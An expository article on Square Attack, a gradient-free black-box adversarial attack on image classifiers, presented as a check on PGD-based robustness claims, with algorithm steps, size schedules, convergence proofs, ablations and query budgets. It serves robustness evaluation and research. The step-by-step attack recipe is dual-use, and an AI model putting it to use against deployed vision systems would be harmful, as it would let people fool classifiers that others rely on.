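# Square Attack as a black-box check on PGD robustness claims in image classification

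## Why a PGD robustness figure needs a second test

An image classifier, today almost always a neural network, gives a picture one score for each class on a fixed list and answers with the highest-scoring class. An adversarial example is a picture altered on purpose, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the answer is wrong. Researchers have proposed many defences against such pictures, and they usually support them with results from one attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the network's gradients towards a damaging change. But PGD can fail on a network that is not robust at all. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) proposes an attack that needs no gradients. It makes random changes to square patches of the picture and uses only the network's scores. If it causes more misclassifications than PGD did, the PGD robustness figure was too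 high.

### Threat models and robust accuracy

Anyone free to repaint the whole picture can change its class, so a claim of robustness needs a limit on the attacker. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a set of guidelines for testing defences, ask authors to state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, which together make up the threat model. In work on image classifiers the term often means just the set of permitted changes. For a picture $x$ with $d$ pixel values between 0 and 1, that set is

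$$S(x)=\{z\in[0,1]^d : \|z-x\|_p\le\epsilon\}.$$

Under the $l_\infty$ norm, no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual limit is 8/255, or eight steps on the 0 to 255 brightness scale. The $l_2$ norm instead limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot if the rest hardly change. Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers need not respect either limit, but they argue for stating one because without a threat model no experiment could refute a robustness claim.

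Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right after an attack has tried to change each one within the limit. Write $f(z)$ for the classifier's answer on $z$, $y_i$ for the correct class of image $x_i$, and $a(x_i)$ for the altered image that attack $a$ returns. Then, over $n$ images,

$$R_a=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1[f(a(x_i))=y_i]\;\;\ge\;\; R=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \min_{z\in S(x_i)}\mathbf 1[f(z)=y_i].$$

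The right-hand side is the true value, and it requires a correct answer at every point of $S(x_i)$. An attack tests only some of those points. Finding a wrong answer proves that the image is not robust, but an attack can miss wrong answers elsewhere in $S(x_i)$, so every attack gives an upper bound on $R$.

Sampling more points at random hardly helps. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails one time in a billion, and a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, define a model's obscurity to an attack as the gap between its true risk and the risk that the attack measures. An obscure model can therefore have the same published figure as a robust one.

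An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, but occasionally a proof supplies a lower bound. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, discuss a classifier for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a verified lower bound of 93.32%. The original evaluation reported 96.38% accuracy under attack. Croce and Hein's attacks reduced that to 93.96%, so the true value lies between 93.32% and 93.96%. Such cases are uncommon because the provable methods often work only on networks designed for them, and most defences can be tested only by attack.

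### How PGD works, and what its settings do

PGD treats the search for an adversarial example as an optimisation problem: maximise a loss $L$, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse, without leaving $S(x)$. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used this update for the $l_\infty$ case:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{S(x)}\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big).$$

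$\theta$ stands for the network's weights. Each iteration computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, moves every pixel value by the step size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and then projects ($\Pi$) the result back into the permitted set. The first point $x^0$ is the original image or a random point near it. A restart is a new run from another random point, and an image counts as broken if any run succeeds.

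The robust accuracy measured with PGD depends on the number of steps and starts, even when the network stays the same. On one MNIST network, with the perturbation limit fixed at $\epsilon=0.3$, Mądry and colleagues measured 93.2% with 40 steps from a single start and 91.8% with 100 steps. With twenty starts, they measured 90.4% using 40 steps per start and 89.3% using 100. Robust accuracy on their CIFAR-10 network fell from 50.0% to 45.8% when they raised the number of steps from 7 to 20.

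Adding steps to PGD does not fix a wrong step size. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size the loss levels off after a few iterations, often at a poor value, so an attack with many iterations can still be weak.

The loss matters at least as much. The usual choice is cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. In terms of the logits $z_i$ (the raw scores before the network turns them into probabilities), its gradient is

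$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}=(p_y-1)\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\nabla_x z_i.$$

When $p_y$ is close to 1, all the other $p_i$ are close to 0, and so is every term in the gradient. In finite-precision arithmetic the gradient can be exactly zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant is enough to cause this without changing any of the classifier's predictions. Croce and Hein showed the effect on a published CIFAR-10 defence. With the original logits, the gradient was zero at almost every pixel and PGD achieved very little. When they divided the logits by a constant, the same attack gave a much lower robustness figure. One remedy is to attack the margin instead. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so it is negative exactly when the classifier is wrong.

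Mądry and colleagues had reasons to trust PGD. When they ran it from 100,000 random starts around individual images, the final loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, though they said their experiments did not rule out isolated points with a far higher loss. The conjecture is also limited to gradient-based attacks on networks whose gradients are informative.

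### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients are useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, all presented as able to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the researchers broke six of those completely and one partially.

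Vanishing gradients are one cause. Overscaled logits produce them, and so do defences that run a long computation on the picture before classifying it. PixelDefend, for instance, uses a generative model to "purify" the picture over many steps, and a gradient that has to travel back through all of them fades out. (In other defences of this type it explodes instead.)

A second cause is a component with no usable derivative, such as JPEG compression or rounding. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) gives non-continuous activation functions as another example. Randomness also masks gradients. If the defence resizes and pads each image at random, the gradient for one draw may point the wrong way for the next, so an attacker has to average over many draws.

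The hardest cause to spot is a loss surface that traps local search, since every component is differentiable and the gradients look normal. Training a network against a weak one-step attack can produce a surface where the gradient near the original image does not help the attack find an adversarial example. The standard remedy is to restart the attack, but this can require a lot of computation. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that earlier researchers needed up to 10,000 PGD restarts to break two defences that train a network to keep its logits small or similar.

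### The logic of the check

Attacks differ in the information they need about the network. A white-box attack, such as PGD, uses the network's weights and gradients. A score-based attack submits images and uses only the scores returned for each class. A decision-based attack uses only the predicted class. A transfer attack builds adversarial examples on a substitute network and tries them on the real one.

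An attacker who has the model's weights can also compute its scores, and so can run any score-based or decision-based attack. The best white-box attack is therefore at least as strong as the best black-box attack. But PGD is only one white-box algorithm, and a given run of it may be far weaker than the best. If a black-box attack leaves a lower robust accuracy than PGD, the evaluator's PGD run was a poor attack and its figure was too high.

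Suppose a classifier labels 850 of 1,000 test images correctly before any attack and 600 correctly under PGD, for a robust accuracy of 60%. A black-box attack with the same perturbation limit then reduces the number to 480. True robust accuracy is therefore at most 48%, and the PGD figure was at least 12 percentage points too high. Anyone can confirm this without a theory about gradients by running the evaluator's adversarial examples through the network. When the black-box attack is Square Attack, such a result is a warning about the PGD evaluation.

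Now suppose, again with invented figures, that the black-box attack fails on 700 of the 1,000 images. The true robust accuracy could be 59%, in which case PGD came close, or it could just as well be 5%, with the two attacks failing for different reasons. The overall figures cannot distinguish these cases, but comparing the results image by image may still lower the upper bound. If the black-box attack broke 10 of the 600 images that PGD could not, 590 images survive both attacks, and the bound drops from 60% to 59%.

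A black-box attack that finds no fault is reassuring only to the extent that it was likely to find one if it existed. Uesato and colleagues ran three gradient-free attacks on an undefended network for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with a perturbation limit of 2/255. Given enough computation, two of the three reduced its accuracy to 0%. With little computation, the same two left accuracy at 29% and 30%, and the third left it at 72%. An evaluator who relied on these weaker attacks would have concluded that an undefended network was considerably robust.

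When Square Attack breaks images that PGD missed, researchers usually suspect gradient masking, but too few PGD steps, a bad step size or a programming error would give the same result. Carlini and colleagues advise checking whether the images that only the black-box attack broke have something in common, and why the gradient attack missed them.

### Where the rule came from

Athalye and colleagues put the rule into general use in 2018, crediting earlier work for the observation behind it. They listed five symptoms of masked gradients:

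- a one-step attack beats an iterative one;
- a black-box attack beats a white-box one;
- an attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks do not;
- a looser limit does not raise the attack's success.

Thermometer encoding, one of the defences Athalye and colleagues tested, was more vulnerable to a black-box attack than to a white-box one. It replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes 1111110000. Because the encoding changes in steps, its gradient doesn't help an attacker. Buckman and colleagues combined the encoding with training on adversarial examples and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against an iterative white-box attack adapted to it. They also reported that examples transferred from another network reduced accuracy to 67%. Athalye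 and colleagues then used the original encoding to compute the network's output but a smooth approximation to compute the gradient, which reduced accuracy to 30%. The transfer attack had exposed the fault, but it left accuracy more than twice as high as the repaired gradient attack did.

Carlini and colleagues turned the symptom into a routine test the following year. They recommend running at least one gradient-free attack and at least one that uses only the predicted class, and checking that these succeed less often than the gradient attacks. There should also be very few images on which only the gradient-free attack succeeds. They describe their checklist as neither necessary nor sufficient, and note that gradient-free attacks can also fail, at that time mostly on randomised models.

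Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, observed that researchers had begun to treat the absence of the five symptoms as proof that a defence does not mask its gradients. They studied defences that inject random noise and concluded that the symptoms do not cover every case. Overstated robustness claims have also continued. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) re-examined a newly proposed defence and found it less robust than hoped. It attributed the general problem to how defences are tested, and recommended that authors try every attack strategy they can before they claim robustness.

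### What earlier gradient-free checks lacked

Before Square Attack, a common choice for this test was SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), an older optimisation method that Uesato and colleagues turned into an attack. It draws a random direction $v$ of $+1$s and $-1$s, evaluates the margin a small distance $\delta$ each way along $v$, and uses the difference to estimate the slope. It averages many such estimates, takes a step, and projects back into the permitted set as PGD does. It needs no derivatives, so it can attack models with non-differentiable components. It reduced accuracy to 0% against JPEG compression on ImageNet, where a transfer attack had left 15%, and lowered PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 75% to 10%.

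SPSA was the weaker attack on networks trained with PGD. Uesato and colleagues measured 51% accuracy under SPSA and 47% under PGD on one such CIFAR-10 network, and SPSA succeeded where PGD failed on only 0.2% of images. They took this as support for PGD but called it "far from conclusive". A year later, *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reported 64.9% under SPSA and 61.1% under PGD as additional evidence that its model's performance was not due to gradient masking. By the logic above, this result does not prove that masking was absent, but it is some evidence, because SPSA has succeeded against masked models.

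The most obvious drawback of SPSA was the amount of computation it needed. In their main experiments, Uesato and colleagues used 8,192 random directions per step and up to 100 steps. Each direction takes two queries (forward passes of the network on one image), so an image that was hard to attack could require about 1.6 million queries, though many attacks finished within ten steps. For PixelDefend, which is itself slow to run, they had enough compute to test only 100 images. Carlini and colleagues add that SPSA has many settings, which can be hard to tune. This is awkward for a check meant to catch badly tuned attacks.

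Researchers also disagree somewhat about how independent of gradients SPSA is. Carlini and colleagues say it works even where the loss surface is hard to optimise over. Andriushchenko and colleagues object that gradient masking also affects black-box attacks like SPSA, because they still follow a gradient estimated from small differences. Square Attack changes one patch of the image at a time by the full permitted amount and keeps each change only if the margin falls, so it doesn't need to estimate a gradient.

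## How Square Attack searches, and what theory says about it

Square Attack is a form of random search, an optimisation method that dates from 1963. Each new random change builds on the last one that helped, so small gains add up, unlike in a series of independent trials. Versions of the method differ mainly in how they sample the changes, and Andriushchenko and colleagues put most of their design work into that step.

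### The $l_\infty$ algorithm

The attack's objective is the margin. Given a picture $x$ of $w\times w$ pixels with $c$ colour channels (three for an ordinary photograph), a limit $\epsilon$ and a budget of $N$ queries, the attack runs as follows.

1. Cover the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide. For each stripe and each colour channel, pick $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random and add it. Clip the result to the range 0 to 1 and query the network for the margin.
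2. Read the side length $h$ of the next square from a fixed schedule.
3. Pick a position at random from all those where the square fits inside the picture.
4. For each colour channel, pick $+2\epsilon$ or $-2\epsilon$ at random and add it to every pixel in the square.
5. Project the result back into the permitted set by clipping each value to within $\epsilon$ of the original and to the range 0 to 1.
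6. Query the network. Keep the new picture if its margin is lower than the lowest so far, and otherwise discard it.
7. Stop if the network now misclassifies the picture or the budget has run out. Otherwise return to step 2.

Adding $2\epsilon$ in step 4 and then clipping replaces any earlier perturbation in the square and keeps the result within the limit. Suppose $\epsilon=0.05$ and a pixel's red value was originally 0.50. If an earlier step lowered it to 0.45, adding 0.10 gives 0.55. If it was already at 0.55, adding 0.10 gives 0.65, which is clipped back to 0.55. Every red value in the square therefore ends up exactly $\epsilon$ above its original, except where that would exceed 1.

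The search visits only the corners of the permitted set, where every value has moved up or down by the full amount. Andriushchenko and colleagues observed that successful $l_\infty$ perturbations usually lie there. Restricting the search to corners makes the problem discrete. A 50-by-50-pixel square in a 224-by-224-pixel picture has 30,625 possible positions and eight colour combinations, so the algorithm draws from 245,000 possible changes.

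Overwriting also lets Square Attack undo bad steps. SimBA, an earlier attack based on random search, adds small steps in orthogonal directions, so a later step cannot undo a bad one. In Andriushchenko and colleagues' experiments, SimBA's success rate levelled off while Square Attack's kept rising.

The stripes alone sometimes cause a misclassification. On VGG-16-BN, an undefended ImageNet network, at $\epsilon=0.05$ the median number of queries was one, so at least half of the successful attacks ended at step 1.

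### How the squares shrink

The schedule has one free parameter, the starting value of $p$, which is the share of the image's pixels that each square covers. For an image $w$ pixels wide and $w$ pixels high, the square's side length is $\sqrt{p\,w^2}$, rounded to the nearest whole number. With 10,000 queries available, the algorithm halves $p$ at queries 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000. On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and colleagues started with $p=0.05$, so the first squares in a 224×224 image have a side of $\sqrt{0.05\times 50{,}176}\approx 50$ pixels.

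| Share of pixels | Side in pixels | Starts at query (budget 10,000) | Starts at query (budget 5,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5% | 35 | 10 | 5 |
| 1.25% | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 0.625% | 18 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.313% | 13 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 0.156% | 9 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.078% | 6 | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.039% | 4 | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.020% | 3 | 8,000 | 4,000 |

Large squares fix the coarse pattern of the perturbation and small ones refine it, much as a gradient method takes shorter steps towards the end. If the attack uses its full query budget on an image without succeeding, four-fifths of those queries use squares of nine pixels or fewer.

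The halving points scale with the query budget. With 500 queries, the squares shrink to 13 pixels by query 50 and to three pixels by query 400. A 500-query attack therefore differs from the first 500 queries of a 10,000-query attack, so an evaluator cannot get its result from the log of the longer run.

AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein assembled in 2020, contains a version of Square Attack that breaks this rule. According to *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks* (Yatsura, Metzen and Hein, 2021), this version starts with $p=0.8$ and stops after 5,000 queries, but places the halving points as if it had 10,000. On a 32-pixel-wide CIFAR-10 picture, its squares start 29 pixels wide and never get smaller than four, whereas the original schedule with its usual $p=0.3$ goes from 18 pixels down to one. On one adversarially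 trained CIFAR-10 network, Yatsura and colleagues measured 50.8% robust accuracy with the original schedule at 5,000 queries and 53.6% with AutoAttack's. On two ImageNet networks, the two schedules performed about equally at that budget.

The choice of $p$ seems to matter little on easy targets. Andriushchenko and colleagues tried values from 0.0125 to 0.4 on an undefended ResNet-50, and with each value the attack fooled the network on all images, using fewer than 140 queries on average. This is useful in a check meant to expose badly tuned attacks, though the researchers did use different values for different datasets.

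### Moving perturbation between windows in the $l_2$ version

Under the $l_2$ norm, all pixels share one limit, so the attack must reduce the perturbation elsewhere to push a square to its maximum. Let $\nu=\hat x-x$ be the current perturbation, where $\hat x$ is the current image. The attack starts with a $5\times5$ grid of tiles that uses the whole limit, $\|\nu\|_2=\epsilon$. At each step, it picks two random windows of side $h$, $W_1$ and $W_2$, sets the perturbation in $W_2$ to zero, and uses the norm this frees to perturb $W_1$ more.

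What it adds to $W_1$ is a fixed pattern $\eta^*$ of length 1, with two centres of opposite sign and values that fade away from each centre without reaching zero. The reason for this shape is that $l_2$ perturbations tend to concentrate on a few pixels. In each colour channel the algorithm draws a random sign $\rho$ and forms

$$\nu_{\text{temp}}=\rho\,\eta^*+\frac{\nu_{W_1}}{\|\nu_{W_1}\|_2},\qquad
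\nu_{W_1}\leftarrow\frac{\nu_{\text{temp}}}{\|\nu_{\text{temp}}\|_2}\sqrt{\|\nu_{W_1\cup W_2}\|_2^2+\frac{\epsilon^2-\|\nu\|_2^2}{c}} .$$

The first formula mixes the new pattern with what was already in $W_1$. The second rescales the mixture so that $W_1$ has the combined squared length of the two windows, plus an equal share of any length lost to earlier clipping to the range 0 to 1.

With one colour channel and $\epsilon=5$, for example, the total squared length is 25. If $W_1$ holds 1 of that and $W_2$ holds 3, the step leaves 4 in $W_1$ and nothing in $W_2$, so the total is still 25. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1 that every candidate's perturbation has length exactly $\epsilon$ before clipping. As in the $l_\infty$ version, the algorithm then queries the network and keeps the candidate only if the margin falls.

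The $l_2$ version is slower. On the undefended ResNet-50 at $\epsilon=5$, it needed 616 queries on average and failed on 0.7% of images. Giving each pixel of the pattern its own random sign raised these figures to 1,050 queries and 3.3%. The choice of starting pattern made little difference.

### What the convergence proof covers

Proposition 2 in the same paper is a convergence result for random search. It concerns a function $g$ to be minimised over all of $\mathbb R^d$, and it assumes that $g$ is smooth, in the sense that its gradient changes by at most $M$ times the distance moved. The random updates $\delta_t$ must average to zero and satisfy two conditions for a step size $\gamma_t$ and positive constants $A$ and $B$:

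$$\mathbb E\|\delta_t\|_2^2\le A\,\gamma_t^2,\qquad \mathbb E|\langle\delta_t,v\rangle|\ge B\,\gamma_t\|v\|_2\ \text{ for every direction } v.$$

The first condition keeps the updates from being too long. The second requires them to have some component, on average, along every direction, so that no way downhill is invisible to the search. With $\gamma_t=\gamma/\sqrt T$, the proposition states that

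$$\min_{0\le t\le T}\mathbb E\|\nabla g(x_t)\|_2\le\frac{2}{\gamma B\sqrt T}\Big(g(x_0)-\mathbb E\,g(x_{T+1})+\frac{\gamma^2AM}{2}\Big).$$

The proof is short. Smoothness bounds the value after an update by the old value, plus the slope term $\langle\nabla g(x_t),\delta_t\rangle$, plus a curvature term of at most $\tfrac M2\|\delta_t\|_2^2$. Because the algorithm discards any update that makes things worse, the new value also never exceeds the old one. Averaging over the draws gives

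$$\mathbb E\,g(x_{t+1})\le\mathbb E\,g(x_t)-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E|\langle\nabla g(x_t),\delta_t\rangle|+\tfrac M2\,\mathbb E\|\delta_t\|_2^2 .$$

The updates average to zero, so the slope term would too if the acceptance rule didn't make each step gain in proportion to the steepness of the surface. If the surface had stayed steep throughout, these gains would have added up to a larger fall in $g$ than actually occurred, so it must have been less steep at some step. The bound on steepness shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$, so halving it takes four times as many steps.

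Square Attack does not meet the second condition, as a counterexample from Andriushchenko and colleagues shows. Let $v$ be a checkerboard of $+1$s and $-1$s, and let the square have a side of two pixels. In each channel, the square has a single sign and covers two $+1$s and two $-1$s of $v$, so its inner product with $v$ is zero wherever it lands. If the gradient looked like $v$, the slope term would be zero for every draw.

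They repair the proof with a variant that draws a separate sign for every pixel of the square and lets squares wrap round the edges of the picture. This variant satisfies both conditions but is a worse attack. If the gradient has a constant sign and size over an $h\times h$ block, its inner product with a single-sign square has size $2\epsilon h^2$. With independent signs, most of the contributions cancel and the typical size is only about $2\epsilon h$. For a square 50 pixels wide, the first is about fifty times larger. Real gradients are often roughly constant over small regions, which is presumably why the single-sign version works better, even though it has no guarantee.

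Even for the variant, the proposition omits the projection that the real attack applies at every step. It also requires smooth activation functions, which excludes the common ReLU because it has a kink at zero. The margin has kinks too, wherever two wrong classes tie for second place. The updates must shrink with $1/\sqrt T$, but a full-strength square cannot be smaller than one pixel.

The proposition also shows only that the expected gradient is small at some point in the run, which means the search has come near a critical point. This could be a local minimum where the classifier is still right, or a flat region. If the network's margin is flat around the original image, the search satisfies the bound before it has changed anything. The proposition therefore gives no reason to expect success against masked gradients, and the evidence for that comes from experiments.

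### Why squares

The argument for squares is based on how convolutional networks, long the standard image classifiers, process a picture. Their first layer slides small filters over the picture, each an $s\times s$ grid of weights, and computes a weighted sum of the pixel values at every position. If an attacker changes each pixel by at most $\epsilon$, the output at one position changes by at most $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights over changed pixels. This bound is largest when the changed region covers the whole filter.

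An attacker who may change $k$ pixels and does not know the weights should therefore choose the shape that contains as many complete filter positions as possible. Proposition 3 gives the maximum, for any $k\ge s^2$ and $s\ge2$, as

$$N^*=(a-s+1)(b-s+1)+\max\{r-s+1,\,0\},$$

with $a=\lfloor\sqrt k\rfloor$, $b=\lfloor k/a\rfloor$ and $r=k-ab$. The best shape is a square, or as near to one as $k$ allows. Take 36 pixels and a $3\times3$ filter. A $6\times6$ square contains 16 complete filter positions, a $4\times9$ rectangle 14, a $3\times12$ rectangle ten, and a $2\times18$ strip none.

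Andriushchenko and colleagues offer this as intuition, and it is little more than that, because it concerns only the first layer and compares upper bounds that the attack may not reach. Many filters detect edges and have weights that sum to zero. Adding a uniform patch to the image changes the output of such a filter only along the patch's border.

The measurements are better evidence. Andriushchenko and colleagues changed one design choice at a time and attacked the undefended ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images, with $\epsilon=0.05$ and a limit of 10,000 queries.

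| Pixels changed at each step | Random signs | Start | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scattered | one per pixel and channel | vertical stripes | 401 | 48 |
| scattered | one per channel | vertical stripes | 339 | 53 |
| square | one per pixel and channel | vertical stripes | 153 | 15 |
| square | one for all channels | vertical stripes | 129 | 18 |
| rectangle | one per channel | vertical stripes | 93 | 16 |
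| square | one per channel | random signs everywhere | 91 | 26 |
| square | one per channel | horizontal stripes | 83 | 18 |
| square | one per channel | vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |

Gathering the scattered pixels into a square cuts the average number of queries from 401 to 153, and giving each channel a single sign then cuts it to 73. With scattered pixels, a single sign only cuts the average from 401 to 339, so the benefit of each choice depends on the other. Squares also need fewer queries than rectangles, 73 against 93, but the difference is smaller than the proposition might suggest. It is unlikely to be due to chance, since ten runs with different random seeds averaged 72 queries with a standard deviation of two.

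Every version in the table fooled the network on every image, so the ablation only compares their speed against an undefended network. It doesn't show how much the same choices lower the robust accuracy of a defended one. Andriushchenko and colleagues also tried three networks with dilated convolutions, whose filters have gaps between the weights, so a small square touches only some of the weights. The attack still succeeded every time, with averages between 48 and 86 queries.

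### Why rescaled logits do not matter

Rescaled logits can defeat PGD on the cross-entropy loss, but Square Attack only ever asks whether one margin is lower than another. If the network multiplies all its logits by $a>0$ and adds $b$, the margin $m$ becomes $a\,m$, and

$$a\,m(\hat x_{\text{new}})<a\,m(\hat x)\iff m(\hat x_{\text{new}})<m(\hat x).$$

With the same random draws, the attack accepts the same squares in the same order and ends with the same image, as long as the constant is the same for every image the attack submits.

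This invariance holds for the margin of the logits. If a network returns probabilities instead, a large logit scale can hinder the attack through rounding. When the top two logits are 20 apart, the runner-up's probability is about $2\times10^{-9}$. In 32-bit arithmetic, one minus that number is exactly one, so the difference between the top two probabilities stays at one for every square that leaves the gap that wide, and the attack rejects all of those squares. The invariance also fails for the targeted version of the attack, which aims at one chosen wrong class. That version uses cross-entropy, and rescaling the logits can change which of two pictures has the lower cross-entropy. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose cross-entropy because, with the margin, the strongest rival class kept changing and successive squares tended to cancel each other out.

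The claim by Andriushchenko and colleagues that their attack "is not affected by gradient masking" is too strong in general, because the search still depends on the model's scores in three ways.

Square Attack needs scores that are informative, precise and repeatable. If the margin were the same for every correctly classified image, no square would count as an improvement, and the attack would keep testing single squares on top of the initial stripes. In the runs that Andriushchenko and colleagues plotted, the margin fell gradually and a single square rarely lowered it by much, so coarse rounding of the scores would hide most of the progress. If the scores are noisy, a margin that is low by chance becomes the value that later candidates must beat.

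### Later work on the search

In *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2025) classify Square Attack as a (1+1) evolution strategy, because each step makes one randomly altered copy of the current perturbation and keeps the better of the two. To test whether a more sophisticated optimiser could make better use of squares, they describe a perturbation by the sizes and positions of 50 squares over a fixed stripe pattern and let several gradient-free methods adjust those sizes and positions.

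On the undefended Inception v3, an ImageNet network, natural evolution strategies (a method that estimates a gradient from random samples) failed on 29.6% of images. Consensus-based optimisation, in which a swarm of candidates drifts towards a weighted average of the best ones, failed on 20.9%, compared with the 0.3% that the original paper reported for Square Attack. When Roith and colleagues dropped the 50-square description and had the swarm add random squares directly to the picture, its failure rate fell to 1.2%. It used 227 queries on average, compared with 197 for Square Attack.

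The attack's efficiency therefore depends on adding the squares one after another as well as on their shape. Consensus-based optimisation has a much richer convergence theory than Square Attack, but when Roith and colleagues altered its random noise in a similar way for another attack, they noted that the standard analysis no longer applied. As with Proposition 2, the proof covers the weaker version of the attack.

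Yatsura and colleagues kept the algorithm but replaced its hand-designed schedule. Their Meta Square Attack uses one small neural network to choose the next square's side length and another to choose its colour. Both networks receive the fraction of the query budget already used and a record of how often recent squares lowered the margin. The team trained them with gradients on a single CIFAR-10 network of its own. After training, the attack needs only the target model's scores, like the original.

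A test on 16 published robust CIFAR-10 networks compared the learned version with the better of the two hand-made schedules. With 500 queries, the learned version lowered measured robust accuracy by a further 4.29 percentage points on average. The gain was 3.87 points with 1,000 queries, 1.63 with 2,500 and 0.38 with 5,000. At 5,000 queries, the learned version did slightly worse on at least one network. The hand-made schedule therefore makes the check somewhat less sensitive when queries are few, but makes little difference by 5,000. Under the $l_2$ norm, the gain was about three points at every query budget, so the original schedule seems to leave more room for improvement there.

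The learned schedule shrinks the squares more slowly while they still succeed often, which a fixed schedule can't do. The colour network learned to choose black and white about 18% of the time each, instead of the 12.5% expected from an even choice. In a separate test on one network, most of the improvement at 500 queries came from the choice of square size.

*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) introduces a more recent attack, RIBA, that replaces random search with a small model trained for each image. The model predicts how a perturbation will affect the scores, and RIBA uses these predictions to choose the next query. On Inception v3, RIBA needed slightly more queries than Square Attack on average (239 against 221), but fewer on the hardest 5% of images for each attack (2,069 against 2,779). This matters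 for a robustness check because images that have survived PGD are likely to be hard.

### Vision transformers

Proposition 3 is about sliding filters, which many current image classifiers do not have. A vision transformer such as ViT-B/16 cuts the image into fixed patches of $16\times16$ pixels, applies the same weights to each patch, and then relates the patches to one another. One can treat a patch as a filter with $s=16$, but its possible positions are 16 pixels apart. A 50-pixel square covers four to nine complete patches, but a 13-pixel square cannot cover any. On a 224-pixel image, the usual schedule reduces the squares to 13 pixels at query 1,000, so the argument for squares no longer applies from that point.

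In practice the attack still works on an undefended transformer. Krone and colleagues ran it on the transformer ViT-B/16 and the convolutional network Inception v3, using 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images for each and $\epsilon=0.05$. It succeeded on 99.9% of images for ViT-B/16 and 99.6% for Inception v3. The average number of queries was similar, at 204 for ViT-B/16 and 221 for Inception v3, but the median was much higher for ViT-B/16, at 102 compared with 31.

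Krone and colleagues conclude that the striped start, which was designed for convolutional networks, does not suit transformers. A higher median with an unchanged average fits that explanation, since a good start mostly helps with the easy images. But the two networks also differ in accuracy and image size, and Krone and colleagues did not test the transformer with a different start, so their comparison cannot show that the stripes are the cause.

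A failed Square Attack may be weaker evidence of robustness for a transformer than for a convolutional network. *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (2021) found transformers harder to fool than convolutional networks, using several attacks, including a decision-based one. *Query-Efficient Hard-Label Black-Box Attack against Vision Transformers* (2024) also found transformers more robust under several decision-based attacks designed for convolutional networks, but not always under a new one designed for transformers. The paper suggests that the choice of attacks may have produced the earlier result. This evidence comes from decision-based attacks, and may not apply to score-based attacks such as Square Attack.

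## How many queries and how many images the check needs

An evaluator has to choose how many queries Square Attack may use per image and how many images to attack. The attack can miss adversarial examples when it has too few queries, so a run with ten queries per image cannot rule out gradient masking, even on a million images. The number of images limits how precisely the result estimates robust accuracy on images that weren't attacked, and ten images are too few for a precise estimate even with a million queries each.

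### Query budgets in use

Published query budgets differ by a factor of 200. Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed 10,000 queries per image in their ImageNet comparisons, already the usual limit for comparing black-box attacks, and 100,000 when the attack had to produce one particular wrong class. They used 20,000 queries and up to 50 restarts on two robust MNIST networks.

Croce and Hein wanted to keep AutoAttack's computation manageable on any network, so they gave its Square Attack a single run of 5,000 queries. For networks with random outputs, they cut the number of steps to 1,000 but averaged 20 forward passes at each step.

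| Use | Steps per run | Runs | Most forward passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, standard version | 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 |
| ImageNet, any wrong class | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| AutoAttack, randomised defences | 1,000, with 20 passes each | 1 | 20,000 |
| ImageNet, one chosen wrong class | 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 |
| Robust MNIST networks | 20,000 | 50 | 1,000,000 |

The attack stops on each image as soon as it succeeds, so most of the computation goes to images it never breaks. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network still classified 8,825 of 10,000 images correctly under the largest budget in the table. Those 8,825 images alone took about 8.8 billion forward passes, which is practical only because MNIST networks are tiny.

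Many evaluators use the default in a software library. Torchattacks, a collection of attacks for PyTorch, defaults to 5,000 queries and one run, like AutoAttack. Unlike AutoAttack, it rescales the size schedule to the budget. This default is high enough for a first check, but a few hundred queries would be too few, as the query curves below show.

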